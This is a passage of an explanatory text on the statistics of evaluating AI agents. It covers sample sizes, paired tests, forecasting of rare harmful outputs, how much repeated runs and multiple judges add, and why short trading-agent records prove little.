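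Showing that one agent is better than another usually takes many more runs than testers expect. A power calculation gives the number needed. The tester first chooses a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good agents. The tester also chooses the power, often 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs each agent needs is approximately

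*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% requires 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200, runs per agent.

| Failure rates to distinguish | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |

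Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for repeated runs of their 500 coding problems. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 percentage points. At that level, each agent needs nine runs of the whole benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts, to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures apply only to performance on those 500 problems, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

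Suppose a second agent handled 8 of the invented pilot's 12 scenarios correctly (67%), compared with 11 (92%) for the first. If each agent had been tested on its own random sample of 12 and the two were equally good, a gap at least this big would appear about 32% of the time. The test is therefore too small to tell whether the agents are equally good.

Small studies also tend to overestimate the differences they find. With 12 independent runs per agent, even an agent that never failed would differ significantly only from one that failed at least five times. Any statistically significant difference observed in a study of this size must therefore be at least 42 percentage points, even if the true difference is 15.

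A tester should choose the target difference before seeing any results. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether to pay for a more expensive agent. Using the observed difference instead is circular, because an unusually large result will make the study appear to have had plenty of power. In one of Jarmak's examples, one configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a five-task test with one run per task, because of a single unusually low score. With three runs per task, the difference was 0.0035, and its confidence interval included zero.

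### Testing both agents on the same scenarios

Giving both agents the same scenarios can reduce the number needed. Some reported posts are hard for any agent, and a random sample might give one agent more of these than the other. When both agents judge the same posts, that source of chance disappears. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

[Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)] / *n*

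Here Var(*A*) and Var(*B*) are the variances of the two agents' scores on individual scenarios. The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is positive when both agents tend to succeed and fail on the same scenarios. If the variances are equal and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, testing both agents on the same scenarios, rather than on separate ones, halves the variance of the difference between their scores.

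Suppose two agents judge the same 200 posts. Agent A gets 20 wrong and agent B gets 40 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. Only the 30 posts that one agent got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. Agent A alone got 5 of these wrong, and agent B alone got 25 wrong. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired passes and failures, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if either agent were equally likely to be the one that got each of these posts wrong. That probability is about 3 in 10,000, compared with about 5 in 1,000 when the same totals come from separate samples. With this pattern of agreement, a study needs about 110 shared posts for 80% power, instead of about 200 separate posts for each agent.

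A paired comparison requires both agents to face the same scenarios, and a shared label doesn't guarantee this. Jarmak planned a paired comparison of coding agents, then found that one agent would receive an altered version of the code and the other the original, so they would be doing different tasks under the same label. The same problem would arise if two trading agents faced the same market episode with different amounts of cash.

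### Many comparisons and early stopping

A 5% significance level limits the chance of a false alarm in one comparison. Suppose a tester makes 36 comparisons between two equally good agents, using the twelve reliability metrics of Rabanser and colleagues in each of the three domains. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Reporting only the significant comparisons would make a chance result look like a finding.

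The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Each of the 36 comparisons would then need a p-value below about 0.14% instead of 5%, which requires larger samples. It is often better to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester plans to give each of two equally good agents 200 posts, but tests for a difference after every 40 and stops as soon as the difference is significant. These five checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Ten evenly spaced checks raise it to about 19%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance and testing only at the end, or by using a sequential method that allows for repeated checks. One such method keeps the overall rate at 5% by requiring a significance level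 of about 1.6% at each of five checks.

Early stopping also affects tests for rare failures. A tester might plan 3,000 runs and, after a single failure, extend the test to 4,750 in the hope of seeing no more. Either no failures in 3,000 runs or one in 4,750 would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate if the tester had fixed the number of runs from the start. But under this plan, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass, so it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

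### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to measure with a practical number of ordinary runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), notes that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. One response is importance sampling, which makes the failure happen more often in the test and then corrects the estimated rate for that increase.

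*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it by altering a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version. Testers sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. In a simplified example, 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

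The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. However, the estimate covers only one fixed prompt, and altering a model this way requires access that people who rent one usually lack. The unsafe version must also produce every kind of failure that the original can. If it almost never produces one of them, the estimate will usually be too low.

Extrapolation avoids creating extra failures. Jones and colleagues use the fact that prompts which cause no harm in a test can still differ in how close they come. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability *p* that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

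ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ is often close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that one prompt in *n* would exceed. In the invented example below, testers measured the first two rows and can forecast the other two because the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity.

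| Prompts at least this risky | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Their method, which fitted a line to the highest scores, gave a forecast that was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

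Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. For a more realistic measure, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, at least a million replies in all. Testing an agent this way would take even more computation, because each sample would be a complete run with many steps and tool calls.

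The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the observed scores and that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using real user prompts marked as toxic and measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

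A rare kind of input can cause errors of this sort. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a type of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of them, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. If the agent's behaviour on the rare type is hard to predict from its behaviour on common inputs, no method of extrapolation can correct the forecast.

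Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that forecasts from small samples become more accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the average squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. However, the training needs examples of the rare inputs. Before developers could train a crisis agent this way or forecast its failures, they would still have to find out which unusual callers it handles badly, such as people who describe a suicide plan in slang or in a mixture of two languages.

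## Why repeated runs of a few scenarios add less information than they seem to

Running each of the invented pilot's 12 scenarios 100 times would produce 1,200 results instead of 12. These results would not be independent, because 100 runs of one simulated caller all involve the same caller. If they were independent, the standard error would fall to a tenth of its former size. How much the extra runs actually add depends on how much the agent's results vary between scenarios and how much they vary between runs of the same scenario.

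### Runs, scenarios and domains

Runs are nested within scenarios, and scenarios within domains. An agent's result can depend on the domain, the scenario and chance in the particular run, and a variance component measures how much each of these contributes to the variation in results. The domain variance σ_d² measures how much the agent's true success rate varies between domains, and the scenario variance σ_s² measures how much it varies between scenarios in the same domain. The run variance σ_r² measures how much results vary between runs of the same scenario. If the agent succeeds on a scenario with probability *p*, the run variance for that scenario is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the agent always passes or always fails.

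If a test has *D* domains, *S* scenarios in total and *N* runs in total, spread evenly, the variance of the overall average is

σ_d²/*D* + σ_s²/*S* + σ_r²/*N*

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Running the same scenarios more times increases only *N*, so it shrinks only the last term.

Suppose the pilot's agent succeeds 90% of the time overall. The variances, invented for this example, are 20 for domains, 700 for scenarios and 180 for runs, in squared percentage points. The table shows what each term contributes when there are three domains.

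| Design | Domain term | Scenario term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 scenarios, 1 run each | 6.7 | 58.3 | 15.0 | 8.9 points |
| 12 scenarios, 100 runs each | 6.7 | 58.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 points |
| 120 scenarios, 1 run each | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 3.7 points |
| 1,200 scenarios, 1 run each | 6.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.7 points |

Adding 1,188 runs of the same scenarios reduces the standard error by less than one point, while adding 108 new scenarios with one run each reduces it by more than five. Even with unlimited scenarios, the standard error would not fall below about 2.6 points, because there are only three domains. The domain term applies to claims about high-stakes work in general, but not to claims about these three domains alone. The formula also treats the domains as a random sample, which the pilot's three are not.

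### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

Within one domain, the intraclass correlation is the scenario variance as a share of the total:

ρ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_r²)

With the invented values above, it is 700/880, or about 0.8. For *n* scenarios with *m* runs each, and a total variance σ² = σ_s² + σ_r², the variance of the average score can be written as

(σ²/*nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance that *nm* independent results would have. The part inside is the design effect, the factor by which nesting inflates that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would carry as much information.

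Suppose testers ask a chatbot 30 questions 100 times each, as researchers have done with questions about suicide, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2, so the 3,000 answers provide only as much information about similar questions as roughly 37 independent answers would (3,000/80.2).

| Runs per question | Answers in total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 33 |
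| 5 | 150 | 36 |
| 10 | 300 | 37 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 37 |

If the chatbot answered 80% acceptably, a tester who treated the 3,000 answers as independent would report a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The correct margin for its performance on similar questions is about 13 points. More runs of the same questions cannot help much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed *n*/ρ, which here is 37.5. A lower intraclass correlation raises that limit, but even at 0.3 the 3,000 answers would give only as much information as about 98 independent ones.

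Researchers in education use the same formula when they assign whole classes to a teaching method. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations in these studies are between 0 and 0.20. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a design effect of 1.95 for 20 students per class and a correlation of 0.05. With 20 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 16.2. Students in a class share a teacher but are different people, whereas runs of a scenario share the agent, its instructions and the starting situation.

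### Intraclass correlations measured in AI systems

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation for models, most of which could search the web. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need reasoning and tools, and 50 from FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. In the main experiments, each model attempted each question 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across GAIA's three difficulty levels and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES.

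GPT-5 scored 77.3% on FRAMES. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper treats all 3,200 runs as independent, which would give this score a margin of error of about 1.5 points. But the paper reports an interval of 69% to 86%, which is nearly six times as wide as that formula implies and fits a calculation based on 50 questions.

The intraclass correlation has also been proposed as a measure of an agent's consistency, with higher values meaning more predictable behaviour. It can mislead because it depends on how much the questions differ as well as on the agent. On GAIA's hardest level, the reported figures imply that GPT-5's results varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's, with a run variance of about 0.09 compared with 0.04. Yet GPT-5 had the higher correlation, 0.629 compared with 0.304. GPT-4o's correlation was low because it failed nearly every question, scoring 6.6%, so its success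 rate hardly differed between questions.

Two sets of questions can also have the same average score but differ in how much scores vary between runs and between questions. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%, one using simple data tables and the other testing whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their scores varied more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore add less information on the table task.

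In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. With the more detailed prompt, and leaving out two models with inconsistent settings, the correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Compared with a single run per problem, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

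These were single answers to coding problems, mostly generated at a low temperature, which reduces variation between runs. An agent that takes many steps may vary more, as the swings on SaaS-Bench's expense claim suggest. Testers therefore need to estimate the correlation for their own agent and scenarios. The invented pilot can't provide this estimate because it has only one run per scenario, so scenario variance can't be separated from run variance.

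### Generalizability theory

In real tests, scores can also vary with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge, as well as with scenarios and runs. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, handles several sources of variation together. In a generalizability study, or G-study, researchers vary each source and estimate its variance component. In a decision study, or D-study, they put those estimates into a formula to predict how precise other designs would be, before anyone runs them.

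*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately learners of English phrase a request. Its worked example is a G-study of 120 responses, each rated five times by each of three models under each of four wordings of the instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Kishore simulated the data with known variances, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

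The purpose of these ratings is to tell good responses from poor ones. Differences between responses have a variance of 1.089, which is the signal. The errors that change the ranking of responses add up to

0.052/*q* + 0.154/*m* + 0.072/(*qm*) + 0.108/(*qmr*)

for *q* prompts, *m* models and *r* runs. The largest number, 0.154, reflects disagreement between models about which responses are better. Only the last term shrinks with more runs. The generalizability coefficient is the signal divided by the signal plus the error, so 1 would mean no error. With two prompts, two models and one run, the error is 0.148 and the coefficient is 1.089/1.237, or 0.88.

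| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models are more dependable than five from the same prompt and model. A researcher who checked only repeated runs would miss this. In Kishore's data, agreement between runs of the same prompt and model was above 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the coefficient for a single rating was 0.74.

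The researcher must also decide which sources of variation are random and which are fixed. If the three models stand for any capable model, disagreement between them counts as error, and the coefficient for four prompts, three models and one run is 0.93. If the researcher will always use these three models, their disagreement doesn't count as error and the coefficient rises to 0.98, but the result then supports no claim about other models.

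Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the same approach to real data. In one test, three language models rated the safety of 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Repeated calls to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many calls. Increasing to five prompts and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

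Messing also re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals account only for variation between reruns of those tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing included variation between tasks and between versions of the agents' surrounding software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

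### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

If adding scenarios requires no extra resources, the best way to use a fixed number of runs is to run each scenario once. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between scenarios is five times the variance between runs of the same scenario. Spreading the runs over 100 scenarios instead of 10 reduces the standard error by 68%.

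Realistic scenarios do cost money, particularly if a clinician has to write and check them. Suppose each scenario costs *c*_s to create and each run costs *c*_r, including judging. A budget *B* then pays for *B*/(*c*_s + *Rc*_r) scenarios with *R* runs each, and the variance of the average is

(σ_s² + σ_r²/*R*) × (*c*_s + *Rc*_r) / *B*

A larger *R* reduces the left-hand bracket but increases the other, because fewer scenarios fit the budget. The product is smallest when

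*R* = √[(σ_r²/σ_s²) × (*c*_s/*c*_r)]

Zhou and colleagues derive this formula for coding problems, and the same reasoning applies to simulated callers. When ρ is 0.8, the run variance is a quarter of the scenario variance. If a caller costs $200 to create and a run costs $2, the best number of runs per caller is the square root of 0.25 × 100, which is 5. The table shows what $12,000 would buy.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Effective sample size |
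|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 57 | 285 | 68 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 62 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 37 |

At these prices, 30 scenarios with 100 runs each cost the same as 57 scenarios with five runs each, but give little more than half the effective sample size. The exact number of runs per scenario is not critical, since any number from 1 to 20 gives an effective sample size of at least 59 for the same budget.

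Testers have to estimate the variance components before they can use the formula. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. In their data, estimates from so few runs were rough but good enough to show whether more repetition was worthwhile. Testers must also subtract the run-to-run noise that remains in each scenario's average, or it will look like a difference between scenarios. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula omits this step, which helps explain why their estimate for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64.

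A tester can also repeat only some of the scenarios. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses disagreement between repeated runs to bound the error, so the interval can be narrower when the repeats agree. On a coding benchmark with a budget of 1,100 outputs, it gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

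### Differences between judges

If a language model judges the runs and passes replies that most judges would fail, it will probably do so on every scenario. Adding scenarios will not correct the resulting error in the score.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured this on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support with 50 scenarios. Each scenario is a ten-turn therapy session with a simulated patient, scored on a scale of 1 to 5 that covers empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Five language models each conducted every session five times, and the same five models judged all the sessions. The variances below are in squared points on that scale.

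| Source of variance | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.005 to 0.034 |
| Run (a repeated session) | 0.002 to 0.100 |
| Judge | 0.132 to 0.523 |

For *n* scenarios, *m* runs of each and *K* judges chosen at random from a panel of *P*, the variance of a model's average score is

σ_s²/*n* + σ_r²/(*nm*) + σ_e²/(*nmK*) + (σ_j²/*K*) × (*P* − *K*)/(*P* − 1)

Here σ_j² is the judge variance and σ_e² covers the remaining noise, including disagreements about particular sessions. The judge term contains neither *n* nor *m*, so only more judges can reduce it. With 50 scenarios, one run of each and one judge, the judge term makes up 96% to 99% of the variance for every model tested. GPT-5.2's sessions averaged 4.51 when Llama 3.3 judged them and 3.39 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. If a helpline required an average of 4, GPT-5.2 would qualify with Llama 3.3 as the judge but not with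 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Having every judge score every session removes the difference relative to the panel, but requires five times as many judgments. CyclicJudge instead assigns the judges in rotation. The tester shuffles the scenarios, then gives the first run to judge 1, the next to judge 2, and so on, returning to judge 1 after the last. Each judge scores an equal share, so lenient and strict judges balance out with only one judgment per run. Without the shuffle, one judge might receive all the scenarios on a particular topic.

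Zhu and colleagues checked how often each method disagreed with the full panel about which model was best. With five judgments per question on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversation questions, a single judge disagreed 51% of the time and the rotation 20%. With ten times as many judgments, the single judge still disagreed about half the time, but the rotation did so only 0.2% of the time. Rankings were more stable on MindEval, where four of the five judges put the models in the same order. A single judge may be good enough to rank models on that benchmark, though not to show that a model meets a fixed standard.

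Judges can disagree about how strict to be and also about which system is better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments and found that this disagreement limits how reliably a single judge can distinguish systems, however many questions the test contains. On MT-Bench, two judges with 30 questions did as well as one judge with 77. The limit nearly disappeared when judges compared two answers instead of scoring each separately. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to use both orders.

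Repeated scores from one judge are a poor substitute for scores from several judges. In an evaluation of emotional support conversations, Huang, Liu and colleagues found that the noise between judges was about 15 times the noise between repeated scores from one judge (*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, 2026).

The panel cannot remove a bias that all its members share, however it is arranged. Kishore simulated this by making every model in the data reward longer responses. The models' ratings still agreed well with each other and with human ratings, and the bias appeared only when Kishore compared response length with the gap between model and human scores. A panel judging crisis conversations could similarly favour long, warm replies that never ask about suicide, so clinicians need to check some of its judgments.

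### When many runs of one scenario are the right choice

Running one scenario many times is appropriate when the claim is about that scenario. A helpline might need to know how its agent responds to a caller who has already taken an overdose. If the agent must give the emergency number at least 999 times in 1,000, then by the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 runs of that scenario without a failure. Every run counts in full because the claim does not extend to other callers. Testing 3,000 different callers once each would measure the failure rate across callers, and could hide a high failure rate in the overdose scenario.

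The same applies to a fixed set of scenarios, such as a list that a regulator requires every agent to pass. The variance of the average is then σ_r²/*N*. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of Zhou and colleagues' 99 problems over five runs of each. The 95% interval was 4.1 percentage points wide for performance on those problems and 18.2 points wide for performance on similar problems. Treating all 495 runs as independent gave a width of 8.6 points, which was too wide for the first purpose and too narrow for the second.

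Repeated runs can also help when testers compare two agents on the same scenarios. Pairing results by scenario can remove much of the noise from differences in difficulty, so chance in the individual runs may become the main source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that reducing this noise can let testers detect differences several times smaller. Estimating pass^k also requires repeated runs.

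Each repeat must be a new run. When Anand first asked judges to score the same answers again, the service connecting the software to the models returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of cases, which would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent. Anand discovered this from the responses' ID numbers. Testers can check these numbers too before counting 100 identical results as 100 runs.

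## Trading: why one market period is close to one observation

A trading test can produce thousands of results in a few weeks, far more than a test with four simulated callers, but many of those results may depend on the same market movements. Suppose an agent opens 1,000 positions in technology shares, 50 a day for 20 days. If technology shares fall 3% one morning, most of that day's bets on a rise will lose money. If technology shares rise over the whole month, the agent may finish with hundreds of winning trades that all won for that reason.

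### The trading day as the unit of analysis

Positions opened on the same day share the same price moves, much as repeated runs of one scenario share the same caller, so a design effect applies to them too. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two large groups of trading agents and found that confidence intervals based on individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow. This is equivalent to counting each observation about six times, so 6,400 positions carry roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

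Barton and colleagues therefore use the market day as their unit of analysis. A tester can do this by adding up the agent's profit for each day and calculating the standard error from the daily totals. Days are not fully independent either, because agents hold positions overnight and a rising or falling market can last for months. For a claim about how an agent performs in markets generally, a month of rising prices is close to one observation, however many trades it contains.

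Running the agent again on the same month doesn't add another month of market data, because the prices are the same each time. Synthetic prices have a similar limit if they all follow one pattern. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, ran five models 900 times in three synthetic markets, which differed in volatility but all covered the same 24-day upward phase. The results did not show which model was best, and none of the runs included a falling market.

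### The Sharpe ratio and the length of a track record

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 15% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%, has an annual ratio of 1.

The ratio is closely related to the *t*-statistic, the number of standard errors between an average and zero, as Benhamou (2018) discusses in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond*. The average of *Y* yearly returns with standard deviation σ has a standard error of σ/√*Y*. Dividing the average return by this standard error gives

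*t* ≈ *S*√*Y*

where *S* is the annual Sharpe ratio and *Y* is the number of years observed. Recording returns every minute instead of every day doesn't help. It produces more returns, but each one has a smaller average relative to its standard deviation, and the two effects cancel out.

A result is significant at the 5% level when *t* exceeds about 1.96. With a measured ratio of 1, reaching that threshold takes 1.96², or about four years. After four years, an agent whose true ratio is 1 has only about an even chance of a significant result, because its measured ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it. Reaching 80% power takes (1.96 + 0.84)², or about eight years.

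| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected *t* is 1.96 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

After two weeks of stock trading, only a measured annual ratio of nearly 10 would be significant.

*The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) shows that, with independent returns, the standard error of an annual ratio is roughly 1/√*Y*, where *Y* is the number of years of data. A measured ratio of 1 after one year therefore has a 95% interval of about −1 to 3. The paper also shows that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 does not generally give the correct annual ratio, because one month's return can be correlated with the next. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) still lists reporting the ratio without its statistical significance among five common mistakes.

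The four-year figure also assumes that returns follow a bell curve. An agent that makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss needs a longer record, because a short one may not include the loss. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, work out the length needed. To show that a ratio is above zero, the number of returns required is

*n* = 1 + [1 − *g*₃*s* + (*g*₄ − 1)*s*²/4] × (1.96/*s*)²

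Here *s* is the measured ratio for one period, such as a month. The skewness, *g*₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis, *g*₄, measures how common extreme returns are. An annual ratio of 1 is equivalent to a monthly ratio of about 0.29. With bell-shaped returns (*g*₃ = 0, *g*₄ = 3), the formula gives 49 months. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it gives 82 months, or nearly seven years.

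### Comparing two agents on the same days

It can take less time to find out which of two agents is better than whether either is good. If both trade on the same days, price moves that affect them equally cancel out of the difference between their daily returns, which helps in the same way as sharing scenarios. If each agent's daily returns have standard deviation σ and the correlation between them is *r*, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − *r*)).

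Suppose both agents have an annual standard deviation of 20%, and one truly earns 10 percentage points a year more than the other.

| Correlation between the agents' returns | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.98 | 1.3 |

Pairing helps a lot only when the agents hold nearly the same things, as two versions of one agent might. It helps much less when one buys shares and the other bets against them. The result also still depends on which period is chosen. An agent that keeps more of its money in shares than the other will tend to win in a rising market and lose in a falling one, so its greater exposure could be mistaken for skill if the test takes place in a rising market.

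### Backtests, selection and leaked prices

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices. Decades of prices are available, but they don't solve the shortage of years, because people who run many backtests tend to report the best one. Over five years, the measured Sharpe ratios of strategies with no skill scatter around zero with a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45. The highest of 45 independent ratios will on average be about 2.2 standard errors above zero, which is a ratio of 1, even though that strategy's expected ratio on new data is zero. LeCompte, summarising work by David Bailey and three co-authors, gives the same threshold of 45 configurations for five years of data.

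With a language model, every change to the wording of the instructions, the model or the data feed counts as another configuration. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects the Sharpe ratio for the number of trials and for returns that aren't normally distributed. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues) proposes repeatedly choosing the best strategy on one half of the history and checking how it ranks on the other half. Both methods require a record of the strategies that failed, which published studies often leave out.

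Testers can also inflate an agent's score by picking validation days at random, because each one then falls between days used to develop the agent, and neighbouring days have much in common. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports on tests of agents that ranked futures contracts. In 26 of 28 runs, the agents scored more than 0.2 higher on random validation days than on a private test. The gaps were narrower when the validation days were in chronological order.

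Language models add a problem that older trading programs didn't have. They learn from text that describes past markets, so a recent model backtested on March 2020 was trained on accounts of that month's crash (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Withholding later news from the agent doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Disguising company names and dates may help, but a model could still recognise a famous crash from the prices.

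The safest test therefore uses prices from after the model's training data ends. For a new model, this leaves only a few months, which is far too short to establish a Sharpe ratio of 1. A tester can get a longer period by using an older model, but the result may not apply to the newer model customers would use.

### A production record of two fleets

Barton and colleagues provide the fullest public record so far of language-model agents trading over weeks and months. They work for DX Research Group, which built and operates both systems they describe.

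| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March (21 days) | 8 June to 15 August (69 days) |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at once |
| Market | 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies built around jokes or trends) | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated, $10,000 per agent |
| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 transactions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 executed orders |

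Perpetual futures are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price, often with leverage, meaning the position is larger than the money the trader puts up.

Neither fleet showed a directional edge, the ability to predict price movements well enough to profit from them. Only 16.2% of the DX Terminal Pro accounts finished with a profit. The DXAP agents had lost $217,000 by 26 July, and would have lost $148,000 even without trading fees. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched sample of human retail traders.

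Barton and colleagues also looked for profitable groups within DXAP, dividing the agents by eight trading styles, six instruction templates and nine cohorts. No group's interval lay entirely above zero. The closest was a cohort with an average gain of 0.23%, whose interval ran from just below zero to 0.47%. A small edge could still exist, since even 69 days of round-the-clock trading gives 80% power to detect an edge only if its annual Sharpe ratio is above 6.

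Having many agents does little to make up for the short period. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active DX Terminal Pro agents bought the same token within one hour. They were all reacting to the same market, and for claims about collective behaviour, all the agents together are only one population.

Several of the group's checks show how much of a trading result can be luck. In one, agents with the same instruction template differed in profit by about $3,500, so any smaller difference between two templates could be noise. In another, shifting an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. Two similar comparisons gave a gain of $17 against a loss of $38, and a gain of $9 against a loss of $75.

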